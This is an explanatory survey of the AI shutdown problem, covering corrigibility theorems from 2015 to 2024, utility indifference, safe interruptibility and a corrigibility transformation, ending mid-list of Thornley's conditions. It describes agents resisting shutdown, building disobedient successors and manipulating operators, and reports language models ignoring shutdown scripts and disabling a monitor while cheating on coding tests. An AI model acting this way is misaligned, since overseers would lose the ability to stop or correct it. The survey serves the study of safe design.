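# Shutdown theorems from 2015 to 2024 and the escapes they closed or left open

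## The shutdown problem and the terms of the theorems

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when people tell it to, leaves that decision to them, and otherwise does useful work. An agent, in this literature, is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its present form in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They proved six results about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. Much of this work is discouraging because, under conditions that seem harmless, an agent capable enough to be useful will often have reason to interfere with its own off switch.

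Most software poses no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which as far as anyone can tell doesn't know that people could switch it off and has no way to stop them, so people alone decide whether it shuts down. The problem arises once an agent understands its situation and can act on the wider world, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and most other goals are also easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

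Suppose a research institute runs an agent whose goal is to discover facts. (Thornley also uses a fact-discovering agent, but the details here are invented.) It has a web browser, an email account and some laboratory robots. The staff find that it has been reading private medical records, and they consider pressing its shutdown button. The agent could hide what it has done, talk the staff out of pressing the button, or copy itself to another server. It could do any of these without ill will or fear of death, simply because it expects to discover fewer facts once it is shut down.

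An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted it to, so there would be no shutdown problem. Thornley looks for another solution because nobody yet knows how to build such an agent reliably. The shutdown button is meant for cases where the agent ends up with the wrong goal.

Some language models have ignored shutdown notices in tests, though it is easy to read too much into this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept answering problems 88% to 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind spelled out how to comply, the resistance disappeared in the three models they tried. The theorems concern what follows from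 an agent's preferences, whatever the agent is made of, so they don't depend on tests like these.

### Two lists of requirements

Soares and colleagues stated their requirements as demands on the agent's utility function, the numerical score that it tries to make as high as possible on average. They assumed that the programmers had already written a normal utility function, U_N, as a first attempt at describing what they want. It may be mistaken, which is why they want a button. The full utility function must then meet five demands:

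1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if people press the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The ban on causing the press is needed because an agent that wants to be off can be dangerous. If the fact-finder wants to be off and cannot reach the button, it can do something alarming, such as publishing the medical records, so that the staff press it. The demand about successors matters if the fact-finder writes the software that runs the laboratory robots. If that software ignores the button, pressing the button stops only part of what the staff wanted to stop.

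Thornley says the agent should (1) shut down when people press the button, (2) not try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. An agent is shutdownable if it stops when people want it to and does not resist, and useful if it pursues its goals competently while nobody has told it to stop. Thornley wants agents to be both, because if the only shutdownable agents were useless, some developers would build useful agents that were not shutdownable.

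The shorter 2024 list omits the 2015 requirement about subagents and successors, so a design can meet the 2024 list and fail the 2015 one. It also omits repairing the button if it breaks and letting people modify the agent, which Soares and colleagues include in corrigibility, their word for an agent's cooperation with correction in general. Thornley acknowledges the omission. In a companion essay, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, he guesses that repairing the button and building only obedient subagents would have to be trained in as separate goals, but says he is unsure about much of this.

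The longer list may not be consistent, though. Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between the demand about successors and the demand to maximise U_N. Making the robot software obey the button takes time that the fact-finder could spend finding facts, and it is unclear how much time it should give up. If it had to give up as much as it takes, the agent might spend everything it has on repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down.

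The lists also differ in wording, which affects which designs qualify. The 2015 demands concern incentives and presuppose a utility function. Thornley's demands concern what the agent tries to do, and "pursue goals competently" allows agents that have no utility function. Thorstad loosens the list further by replacing the button with any request to shut down. He also drops the ban on causing such a request, arguing that an agent about to bring on a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

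### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests thinking of it as one possible life of the agent. For example, the fact-finder might discover four facts and stop tonight, or discover ten and stop next week. The agent rarely knows which life an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are sets of possible trajectories, each with a probability. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

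The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the fact-finder's utility is the number of facts it discovers, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the staff will press the button tonight. It ends with 4 facts if they do and 10 if they don't, so leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Suppose it could instead lock the door to the room with the button. This takes time, so it discovers one fact fewer either way, but the chance of a press falls to 10%. Locking the door has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, so an expected utility maximiser locks it. The staff's wishes affect the calculation only through the probability that they press the button.

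Utilities like these can be worked out from an agent's preferences and need not be anything the agent feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this method works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a short list of conditions. Two of those conditions matter throughout what follows.

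Completeness and transitivity are both defined using weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. Its preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. Plain "preference" means strict preference, where the agent weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X.

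An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The first is indifference, where any improvement to either option, however small, produces a preference. If you don't care which of two identical mint cones you get, and the server adds chocolate chips to one, you take that one. The second is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of an option. In Thornley's example, you have no preference between pistachio and mint, and you still have none after the server adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint choc chip to plain mint. A preferential gap need not survive every change. Thornley says he would choose the pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint.

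Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Ranking options by a single number each also rules them out, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint choc chip, while mint choc chip would need a higher utility than mint.

If the fact-finder is indifferent between stopping tonight with four facts and stopping next week with six, then a seventh fact next week makes it prefer to stop next week. That preference gives it a reason to keep the staff away from the button. If it instead has a preferential gap between the two options, it might still have no preference even with the seventh fact.

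Philosophers disagree about whether people have such gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some think we just don't know which option is better, and others think "better" is vague in these cases. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the ice-cream pattern shows a gap only if we assume Transitivity. Someone who insisted on Completeness could say that you are indifferent between pistachio and each kind of mint, and that your preferences are intransitive.

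This matters less for engineering than it might seem. Thornley's later work uses "preference" as shorthand for behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. In that sense, the ice-cream pattern is certainly possible, whatever goes on inside the agent. Even if Raleigh's opponent of gaps is right about how to describe the pattern, an agent that shows it still breaks one of the two conditions, so a theorem that assumes both won't apply to it.

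### How an impossibility result guides design

The negative theorems have the same form, which is that if an agent meets certain conditions, then it has certain preferences or will interfere with the button. So anyone who wants to build an agent that never interferes must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley adds that people who are unsure what they have built should be no more confident that the agent won't try to manipulate the button than they are that it violates at least one condition.

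A shutdownable agent must break at least one of a theorem's conditions, but breaking one may not be enough. An agent that breaks one may still interfere with its shutdown button for some other reason, or may not be useful. So Thornley asks of each condition whether we could feasibly train a useful agent to break it, and whether breaking it would help keep the agent shutdownable. One of his conditions is, roughly, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. Breaking it fails the first test, because it is hard to see how an agent that never looked ahead could be useful. Another is that the agent's preferences are transitive. Perhaps we could train a useful agent with intransitive preferences, but Thornley doesn't see how that alone would stop it from guarding its button. In his first pass through the conditions, he found none for which both answers were clearly yes.

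Thornley calls this work constructive decision theory, the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to make them behave that way. Neither question is about whether the agent would be rational. Proof that a design violates some ideal of rational choice therefore counts against it only if the violation also makes the agent less safe or less useful.

It also helps to distinguish the proofs from the commentary on them. Thornley proves, for example, that agents with certain kinds of preferences must prefer some longer lives to some shorter ones, or the reverse. He interprets this to mean that such agents will *often* interfere with the shutdown button, which depends on how often they get the chance.

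From here on, "escape" means a proposed design meant to avoid a theorem's conclusion, either by violating one of the theorem's conditions or by accepting part of the conclusion. Each escape has one of four outcomes.

Proof closes some escapes, because the design still meets every condition of the theorem and so the conclusion applies. For example, a designer might give the fact-finder complete and transitive preferences, have it prefer more facts to fewer, and hope that it will have no preference about when it stops. Thornley's Second Theorem rules this out, by the same reasoning as with the seventh fact.

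Other proposals do break a condition of a theorem, so their critics have to rely on informal argument instead of proof. For example, one could train the fact-finder to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that the agent has no such dislike, so it does not cover this agent. Thornley replies that nobody can currently check whether the trained dislike is general enough to cover methods of tampering that the trainers never thought of, or strong enough to withstand a very large temptation. He may be right, but his claim is about current methods of training and verification, and better methods could overturn it.

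Some escapes make the agent less useful. An agent that cares much more about what happens today than about what happens tomorrow has little reason to act now to avoid a shutdown tomorrow. It will also neglect projects whose benefits take time to arrive, and Thornley's Third Theorem links this loss to the gain in safety. Thorstad calls performance lost this way a "safety tax" and argues that whether to accept it depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is.

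The other escapes are still open. Soares and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximisation altogether, but could not say what would replace it. Thornley described giving up Completeness as work in progress when he published his theorems. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) start from Thornley's three requirements and give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it. They show that such a ranking meets the requirements in theory. But they concede that it is hard to learn from data about people's preferences, so Thornley's question about training remains unanswered.

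## Setting the payoff for shutdown: the 2015 theorems

The fact-finder locks the door because a press of the shutdown button would leave it with 4 facts instead of 10. Designers could try to solve this by changing the payoffs. They would keep an ordinary expected utility maximiser, with all the competence that brings, and raise the value of shutdown until the agent has nothing to gain by interfering. This approach is attractive because it needs no new theory of agency and no special deference to the button. Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015, and their six theorems show how far it can succeed.

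### Three steps and two thresholds

In the model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Some of the available second actions count as shutting down. The agent picks the second action to get the most utility given what it has observed, and it picks the first action knowing that it will do so. It can interfere with the button only through its first action.

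If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from U_N, the normal utility function. If somebody does, it comes from U_S, which assigns more utility to shutting down than to anything else, so the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume somebody can write U_S. For example, an agent in the middle of a construction project might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrived.

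The remaining question is how much utility U_S should assign. Adding a constant to U_S affects only outcomes in which someone presses the button, so it changes how those outcomes compare with the rest. Adding the same constant to every outcome would leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

Call the payoff for shutting down c. Suppose the agent's normal first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 0.5 chance that somebody will. Interfering costs 1, so it is worth only 9 if nobody presses. The agent has three options:

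- It can leave the button alone, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c.
- It can try to prevent the press, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. This gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c.
- It can try to cause the press, which raises the chance to 0.9. This gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

Preventing the press beats leaving the button alone when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, or c < 7.75. Causing the press beats leaving the button alone when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, or c > 10.25.

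| Payoff for shutdown | Leave alone | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

The general proof is the same calculation with variables instead of numbers. Let v be the value of the normal action if nobody presses, q the chance that nobody does, k the utility lost by interfering, d the amount by which interfering shifts q, and c the payoff for shutdown. The expected utility of preventing the press minus that of the normal action is d(v − k − c) − qk, which is positive whenever c is below (v − k) − qk/d. This proves 2015 Theorem 1, that the agent prefers to prevent the press if the payoff for shutdown is low enough. By Theorem 2, the agent prefers to cause the press if c is high enough, meaning above (v − k) + qk/d. With the numbers above, the thresholds are 9 − 1.25 and 9 + 1.25.

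The gap of 2.5 between the thresholds comes entirely from the cost of interfering. If interfering costs 0.1 instead of 1, the safe payoffs run only from 9.775 to 10.025. If it costs nothing, the only safe payoff is exactly 10, and even then the agent merely has no preference about whether to interfere. More capable agents will tend to find less costly ways to interfere, so the designers need to set the payoff more precisely for those agents, which are also the ones they would most like to be able to stop.

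Theorems 1 and 2 allow for a safe payoff. In the toy model, Soares and colleagues identify it as the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Outside the toy model, the designers may not know that number when they build the agent, and it will change. Suppose the fact-finder discovers a large archive that raises the value of its normal action to 20. The lower threshold rises to 17.75, and a shutdown payoff of 10 now gives it an incentive to lock the door. If instead a virus wipes its notes and the normal action is worth only 3, the upper threshold falls to 3.25, and the same payoff gives it an incentive to get the staff to press the button.

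### Utility indifference

A payoff that adjusts itself would avoid this. Armstrong (2010) had already proposed one in *Utility indifference*. He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it turns on humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Making destruction worth as much to the AI as successful defection would remove its reason to do so, but this requires knowing how much defection is worth to it, and anyone who knew that would do better to set that value to zero.

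Armstrong avoids this by calculating the number from the agent's own expectations. He picks an event, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement, that will set off the explosives. In the worlds where the event happens, he adjusts the agent's utility by subtracting the utility it expects in those worlds and adding the utility it expects in the worlds with the same history where the event doesn't happen. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the event happens. Armstrong proved that before the event, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the event's probability.

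Soares and colleagues fitted a version of this into their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correcting term, f, that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N, given a and no press] − E[U_S, given a and a press]

E is the expected value. The first part of f is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have gained by continuing, so the agent has no reason to prevent the button press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S, so it has no reason to cause the press.

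Suppose U_S is 1 for shutting down. For the normal action, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If the agent interferes to cause or prevent a press, f is 9 − 1 = 8, and the outcome is worth 9 with or without a press. So the agent chooses between 10 and 9, and the press probabilities that Theorems 1 and 2 depended on no longer affect the choice.

Three theorems make up the positive case:

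- **Theorem 3:** After a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with U_S would, so it shuts down. The correcting term depends only on the first action, which by then is in the past, so it adds the same amount to every option.
- **Theorem 4:** Between any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N given that nobody presses the button. It won't give up any of that value, however little, to change the chance of a press.
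- **Theorem 5:** In choosing its first action, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it carries on like a U_N maximiser afterwards too.

The designers don't need to know what continuing is worth, because the extra term tracks the agent's own estimate as its prospects rise and fall. Interference doesn't have to reduce the agent's utility by much either, since any loss above zero is enough to deter it. The method works for any U_N, including a badly mistaken one, which is the case a shutdown button is for. The agent is also no less useful while the button stays unpressed. Armstrong adds that if such an AI does decide to defect, it will probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

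### Successors that ignore the button

The problem arises when the agent's first action affects how well a shutdown will go. Suppose the fact-finder is writing the software for its laboratory robots. Software that ignores the shutdown button is slightly quicker to write, so it leads to 10.01 facts instead of 10. Suppose also that, after a press, U_S is 1 if everything stops and −1,000 if the robots carry on.

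With obedient software, the correcting term f is 10 − 1 = 9, and a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10. With software that ignores the button, f is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, and a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01. Because f cancels the whole loss, the agent writes the software that ignores the button to gain a hundredth of a fact.

Theorem 6 generalises this. If one action is better than another by U_N when nobody presses the button, and worse by U_S when somebody does, the agent prefers it, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss. The agent would have no preference between obedient and disobedient successors if both did equally well by U_N, but it won't give up any U_N to make them obedient. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that this also covers changes the agent makes to itself. An agent that can rewrite its own code has no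 reason to keep its shutdown routine if dropping it saves any effort at all.

This failure is hard to patch because it follows from the property that makes the design useful. By Theorem 5, the agent acts just like a true U_N maximiser that expects no button press, and such a maximiser would write the quicker software. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but gives agents an incentive to act as if they had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

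### The coin toss

The other failure is that the correcting term can give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected U_N given no press would be 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds it.

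The arm has no effect on the coin. The agent gains because tails now comes with a shutdown, and the agent is compensated for a shutdown at the rate for heads. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's charge against evidential decision theory. Under that theory, agents choose actions for what they would indicate as well as what they would cause.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, under which the agent will accept no loss to change the chance of a press. Loss there means a drop in expected U_N given no press, and the arm raises that quantity. By any ordinary measure, the agent will give up a good deal. If building the arm used up 4 points whichever way the coin landed, the agent would still build it, because 10 − 4 = 6 is more than 5.

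A coin and a small arm are harmless, but the same incentive could be dangerous elsewhere. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people shut it down. It can also have an incentive to prevent the press. If the staff tend to press the button just when the agent has had what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the staff. So the design violates the bans on both causing and preventing the press, even though it passed the tests in Theorems 1 and 2. Those theorems cover only manipulation in which the agent gives up some U_N to shift the odds of a press.

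### Why the 2024 theorems leave it alone

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents, but they don't apply to agents that use utility indifference. They assume Option Set Independence, the condition that an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available, and utility indifference violates this condition.

Suppose the fact-finder can stop tonight with four facts or continue and end with eight. The correcting term makes stopping worth eight, so the agent is indifferent. If the agent gains another way of continuing that leads to ten facts, the term makes stopping worth ten. The agent then prefers stopping tonight to ending with eight, even though neither of those options has changed.

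This also lets the agent avoid the argument about the seventh fact. When next week's total rises from six facts to seven, the payoff for stopping tonight also rises by one fact, so the agent stays indifferent. Thorstad calls the condition that the agent violates Menu-Independence, and notes that some authors reject it as a requirement on choice. For an engineer, it matters more that violating the condition in this way makes the agent indifferent to the button.

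The case against utility indifference comes from the 2015 work itself. Theorem 6 proves that the design fails the requirement about successors. Someone who prefers Thornley's shorter list could dismiss that failure but not the coin-toss failure, because both lists forbid the agent from causing the button to be pressed.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry the robot inside, which earns it 0. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, carrying boxes earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside.

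Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's way of choosing actions, rather than compensating the agent. An agent is safely interruptible if, however many interruptions it has been through, it comes to act as though there will never be another. Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. A Q-learning agent estimates an action's value from the reward it has just received plus the value of the best action available next, whether or not it takes that action. An interruption changes what the agent does next but not which action was best, so it has no lasting effect on the estimates. Sarsa is a similar method, but it uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so a Sarsa agent can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions unless its designers make a simple change to the method.

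An agent that plans ahead for interruptions doesn't have the property. In one of their examples, the best course of action is worth 2 if nobody interrupts it, and another, which nobody ever interrupts, is worth 1.8. If the first is interrupted at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account does better by choosing the second.

This is close to Theorem 5, since both designs produce an agent that acts as if the button will stay unpressed. But the interrupted Q-learner gets no compensation, so it has nothing to gain from the coin-toss arm. Tails is worth 0 to it whether or not a shutdown follows. It still fails the test about successors for the same reason as before. An agent that ignores the possibility of a press won't spend time preparing its robots for one. A practical drawback is that the proof for agents that are still learning requires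 a press to sometimes have no effect, so that the agent can explore. The chance that a press works must rise towards certainty over time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), called safe interruptibility a new angle of attack on corrigibility. Arbital's assessment is less favorable. A Q-learner can't represent the possibility of being interrupted, so it doesn't resist interruption. An agent that understood its situation could probably represent that possibility, and such agents are the ones that pose the shutdown problem.

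### Making the agent prepare for a press

Another repair makes the agent give weight to the shutdown case without letting it gain by changing the odds of a press. The simplest version, which Arbital describes, uses fixed weights. The agent gives 75% of the weight to U_N in worlds where the button isn't pressed and 25% to U_S in worlds where it is, whatever it believes about the real chances. This solves the problem with the robots, because a loss of 1,000 under U_S now counts at a quarter of its size and nothing offsets it.

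It doesn't solve the coin problem. The arm still makes "no press" equivalent to "heads", so the U_N part of the sum rises from 0.75 × 5 to 0.75 × 10. Arbital gives a larger-scale version, in which an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. In the agent's odd calculation, this moves the disaster into the worlds where U_N doesn't count.

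Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also removes this incentive. The agent works out what would happen if an outside intervention fixed the button as unpressed, rather than what is likely given that nobody presses it. It does the same for a press, then adds U_N in the first scenario to U_S in the second. With the button fixed as unpressed, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads whether or not the agent builds the arm, so both options are worth 5, minus any utility lost by building it. In the robot example, the agent also correctly prefers obedient software, which scores 10 + 1 = 11, to software that ignores the button, which scores 10.01 − 1,000.

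So causal indifference passes both of the tests that utility indifference failed. Arbital raises the suspicion that cutting the button off from its causes will make the agent misjudge the real world, where a press is often a sign of something else. For example, if staff press the button only during a fire, an agent that plans for a press but not for a fire may plan badly.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares these proposals in a single framework. It calls an agent shutdown instructable if the agent is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. An obedient agent shuts down when the human asks, as do any agents it has made. An agent that ensures vigilance makes sure the human asks whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. People can shut down a cautious agent without suffering for it. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent does at least as well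 by the human, on average, as a neutral baseline.

Utility indifference produces a slightly weaker form of this, in which the agent obeys in the situations it actually expects to meet, but only under four assumptions:

1. Whatever the agent does in pursuit of its normal goal, the human stays vigilant.
2. Whatever it does in pursuit of that goal, it is still able to obey afterwards.
3. Every instruction has some chance of being given.
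4. Shutting the agent down never does harm.

The second assumption assumes away the problem of the robots. In its place, causal indifference needs only the much weaker assumption that some obedient course of action exists, and it doesn't need the third assumption. But it still needs an assumption like the first, and Carey and Everitt show what can happen without one.

In their counterexample, the agent can manipulate its human operator, who is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. Without manipulation, the operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one. After manipulation, they sometimes fail to ask. The agent also earns a small reward for manipulating the operator, and it does so under either kind of indifference. It then obeys every instruction, but the operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down at once. Their running example is a chatbot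 that tries to make conversations last as long as possible. It might flatter people to keep them talking, and people who enjoy the flattery may not think to switch it off. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to manipulate people in order to control the shutdown button, but not its other incentives to manipulate them.

In 2023, Carey and Everitt concluded that no existing algorithm met all of the criteria for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had set out. They proposed an algorithm that maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. It works by definition, but applying it directly requires the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that could just build an agent to maximise it.

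### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to do better. His method takes almost any goal and turns it into one that accepts shutdown and other changes, at no cost to performance. He says that it meets four of the five 2015 demands, and that an extension deals with the remaining one, about successors. It works in three stages:

1. Every action comes in two versions. In one the agent accepts any shutdown request that arrives, and in the other it refuses at no cost.
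2. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would earn in the long run, under its original goal, if it took the action and refused all requests. It receives that predicted amount at once, whichever version it picks, and cares about nothing later.
3. It receives a small bonus for picking the version that accepts.

This example uses the numbers from Theorems 1 and 2 again, with a bonus of 0.5. If the agent could refuse to shut down, the normal action would be worth 10 and interfering would be worth 9. So the normal action is worth 10.5 if the agent accepts and 10 if it doesn't, while interfering is worth 9.5 or 9. The agent therefore takes the normal action and accepts.

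The free refusal is meant to remove any reason for interference that would lower the agent's payoff, because an agent that can ignore the button doesn't need to stop anyone from pressing it. The bonus then makes refusing slightly worse than accepting. It rewards willingness to shut down rather than the shutdown itself, so unlike simply raising the payoff, as in Theorem 2, it gives the agent no reason to cause a shutdown.

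Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to resist updates, and that until the first request arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have without the transformation. The proof covers any goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. The performance result also assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to the goal behind it. One gap from 2015 remains, because an agent that can block requests without any loss has no preference about whether to do so. Hudson advises designers to make sure that tampering always causes the agent some loss.

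The method passes the coin-toss test. If the agent were going to refuse every request, tails would still be worth 0 even with an arm that pressed the button on tails, so the arm would be worth 5 minus the utility lost in building it. Utility indifference failed because an unpressed button was evidence that the coin had landed heads, but a refused request is no evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues were right in this case when they guessed in 2015 that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem.

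The transformation has more trouble with successors. Without the extension, it handles the laboratory robots worse than utility indifference did. The agent's reward is calculated as if the agent itself would refuse shutdown, but obedient robots would still stop when someone pressed the button, and the agent would count the facts they would have found as a loss. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid writing obedient software even when doing so uses no resources.

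Hudson's extension removes that reason by letting the agent refuse on behalf of its successors as well. It then adds a penalty, larger than anything the agent could gain, for every action that creates a successor without the same property. That penalty outweighs the hundredth of a fact that the fact-finder would gain. But the proof assumes that the set of such actions is known, and Hudson leaves its full definition to others. He suggests counting, for now, any action that trains a neural network on a goal without the property. If the fact-finder found a way to produce robot software through an action outside the set, it would still gain its hundredth of a fact. This kind of loophole made Soares and colleagues distrust penalties. The performance guarantee also means something different here, because it compares the agent with one that already faces the penalty, so the time spent writing obedient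 software doesn't count as a loss in performance.

The experiments are small, but they bear on the earlier theorems. In one, agents crossed a grid to reach a target and could receive a shutdown request on the way. Requests arrived 90% of the time, and the transformed agents shut down in 89% to 92% of the tests where requests were possible. None of the alternatives reached 10%. Agents that had no option to refuse often learned to push a button that disabled the requests, as Theorem 1 predicts. In another experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking certain fruit under supervision triggered a change to their goal. A large reward for accepting the change worked about as well overall as the transformation, but agents with that reward often passed up ripe fruit next to them to get their goal changed, which is a small example of the problem in Theorem 2.

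Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation is supposed to leave the original goal alone. The experiment shows that the models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but not whether training would instil it.

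Thornley's theorems may not apply to this design either. He assumes that an agent ranks its actions by what it expects to happen if it takes them. The transformed agent ranks them by what would happen if it refused to shut down, even though it doesn't refuse. The objections to it are therefore practical. It needs good predictions about a refusal that it is never supposed to carry out. It also accepts requests only through the channels that its designers have chosen, and in the grid experiment the intended behaviour included disabling a shutdown mechanism that wasn't one of them. The agent might therefore obstruct staff who tried to unplug it instead of using the button.

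The transformation doesn't help with the flattering chatbot. If flattery lengthens conversations, it earns the bot just as much reward on the assumption that the bot refuses to shut down, so the transformed bot flatters people as before. It will shut down when asked, but people may never ask it to. Hudson accepts that an agent can prevent its own shutdown as a side effect of something else, and suggests that work on making agents cautious about side effects could address this.

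## Agents beyond expected utility: the First and Second Theorems

All six of the 2015 theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility, so perhaps only those agents have the problem. Soares and colleagues left this possibility open. They thought it quite likely that people would eventually describe corrigible agents in a framework nothing like theirs.

Thornley argues that the shutdown problem extends well beyond expected utility maximisers. This matters for modern neural networks because nobody writes a utility function into them, and training may give them preferences with gaps, or odd attitudes to risk, that no utility function could represent. In his First Theorem, he proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. He uses his Second Theorem to argue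 that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

### A choice about nothing but the button

Time in Thornley's model moves in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and it has beliefs about the lives that each action might lead to. The First Theorem concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions available:

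| Action | What the agent does | Chance of a press | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Tries to stop people pressing the button | f | 0.1 |
| Leave | Leaves the button alone | g | 0.5 |
| Cause | Tries to bring about a press | h | 0.9 |

The exact numbers don't matter as long as f is less than g and g is less than h. The agent shuts down at once if somebody presses the button and keeps running otherwise. The three actions change only the chances of those two results. In the earlier example, the fact-finder lost time by locking the door and discovered one fact fewer. In a shutdown-influencing state, locking the door takes no time, so if nobody presses the button, the agent discovers as many facts as it would have with the door open.

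An agent that reliably picks Prevent is shutdown-averse in that state, and one that reliably picks Cause is shutdown-seeking. The same agent can be shutdown-averse on Monday, when its work is going well, and shutdown-seeking on Friday, when it expects further work to spoil its results.

The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so a fact-finder that wrongly thinks a lock would keep the staff out has the same reason to lock the door as one that is right.

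Some ways of lowering the chance that the shutdown button is pressed are innocent. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent obedient, which also helps convince its programmers that it is safe. Another agent might do good work and give nobody a reason to press the button. The First Theorem's proof uses only the probabilities, so it covers these actions as well as the sinister ones. The worry is that an agent that cares only about this chance has no reason to favour the innocent methods.

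### The six conditions

- **Option Set Independence:** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and it uses those predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it now.
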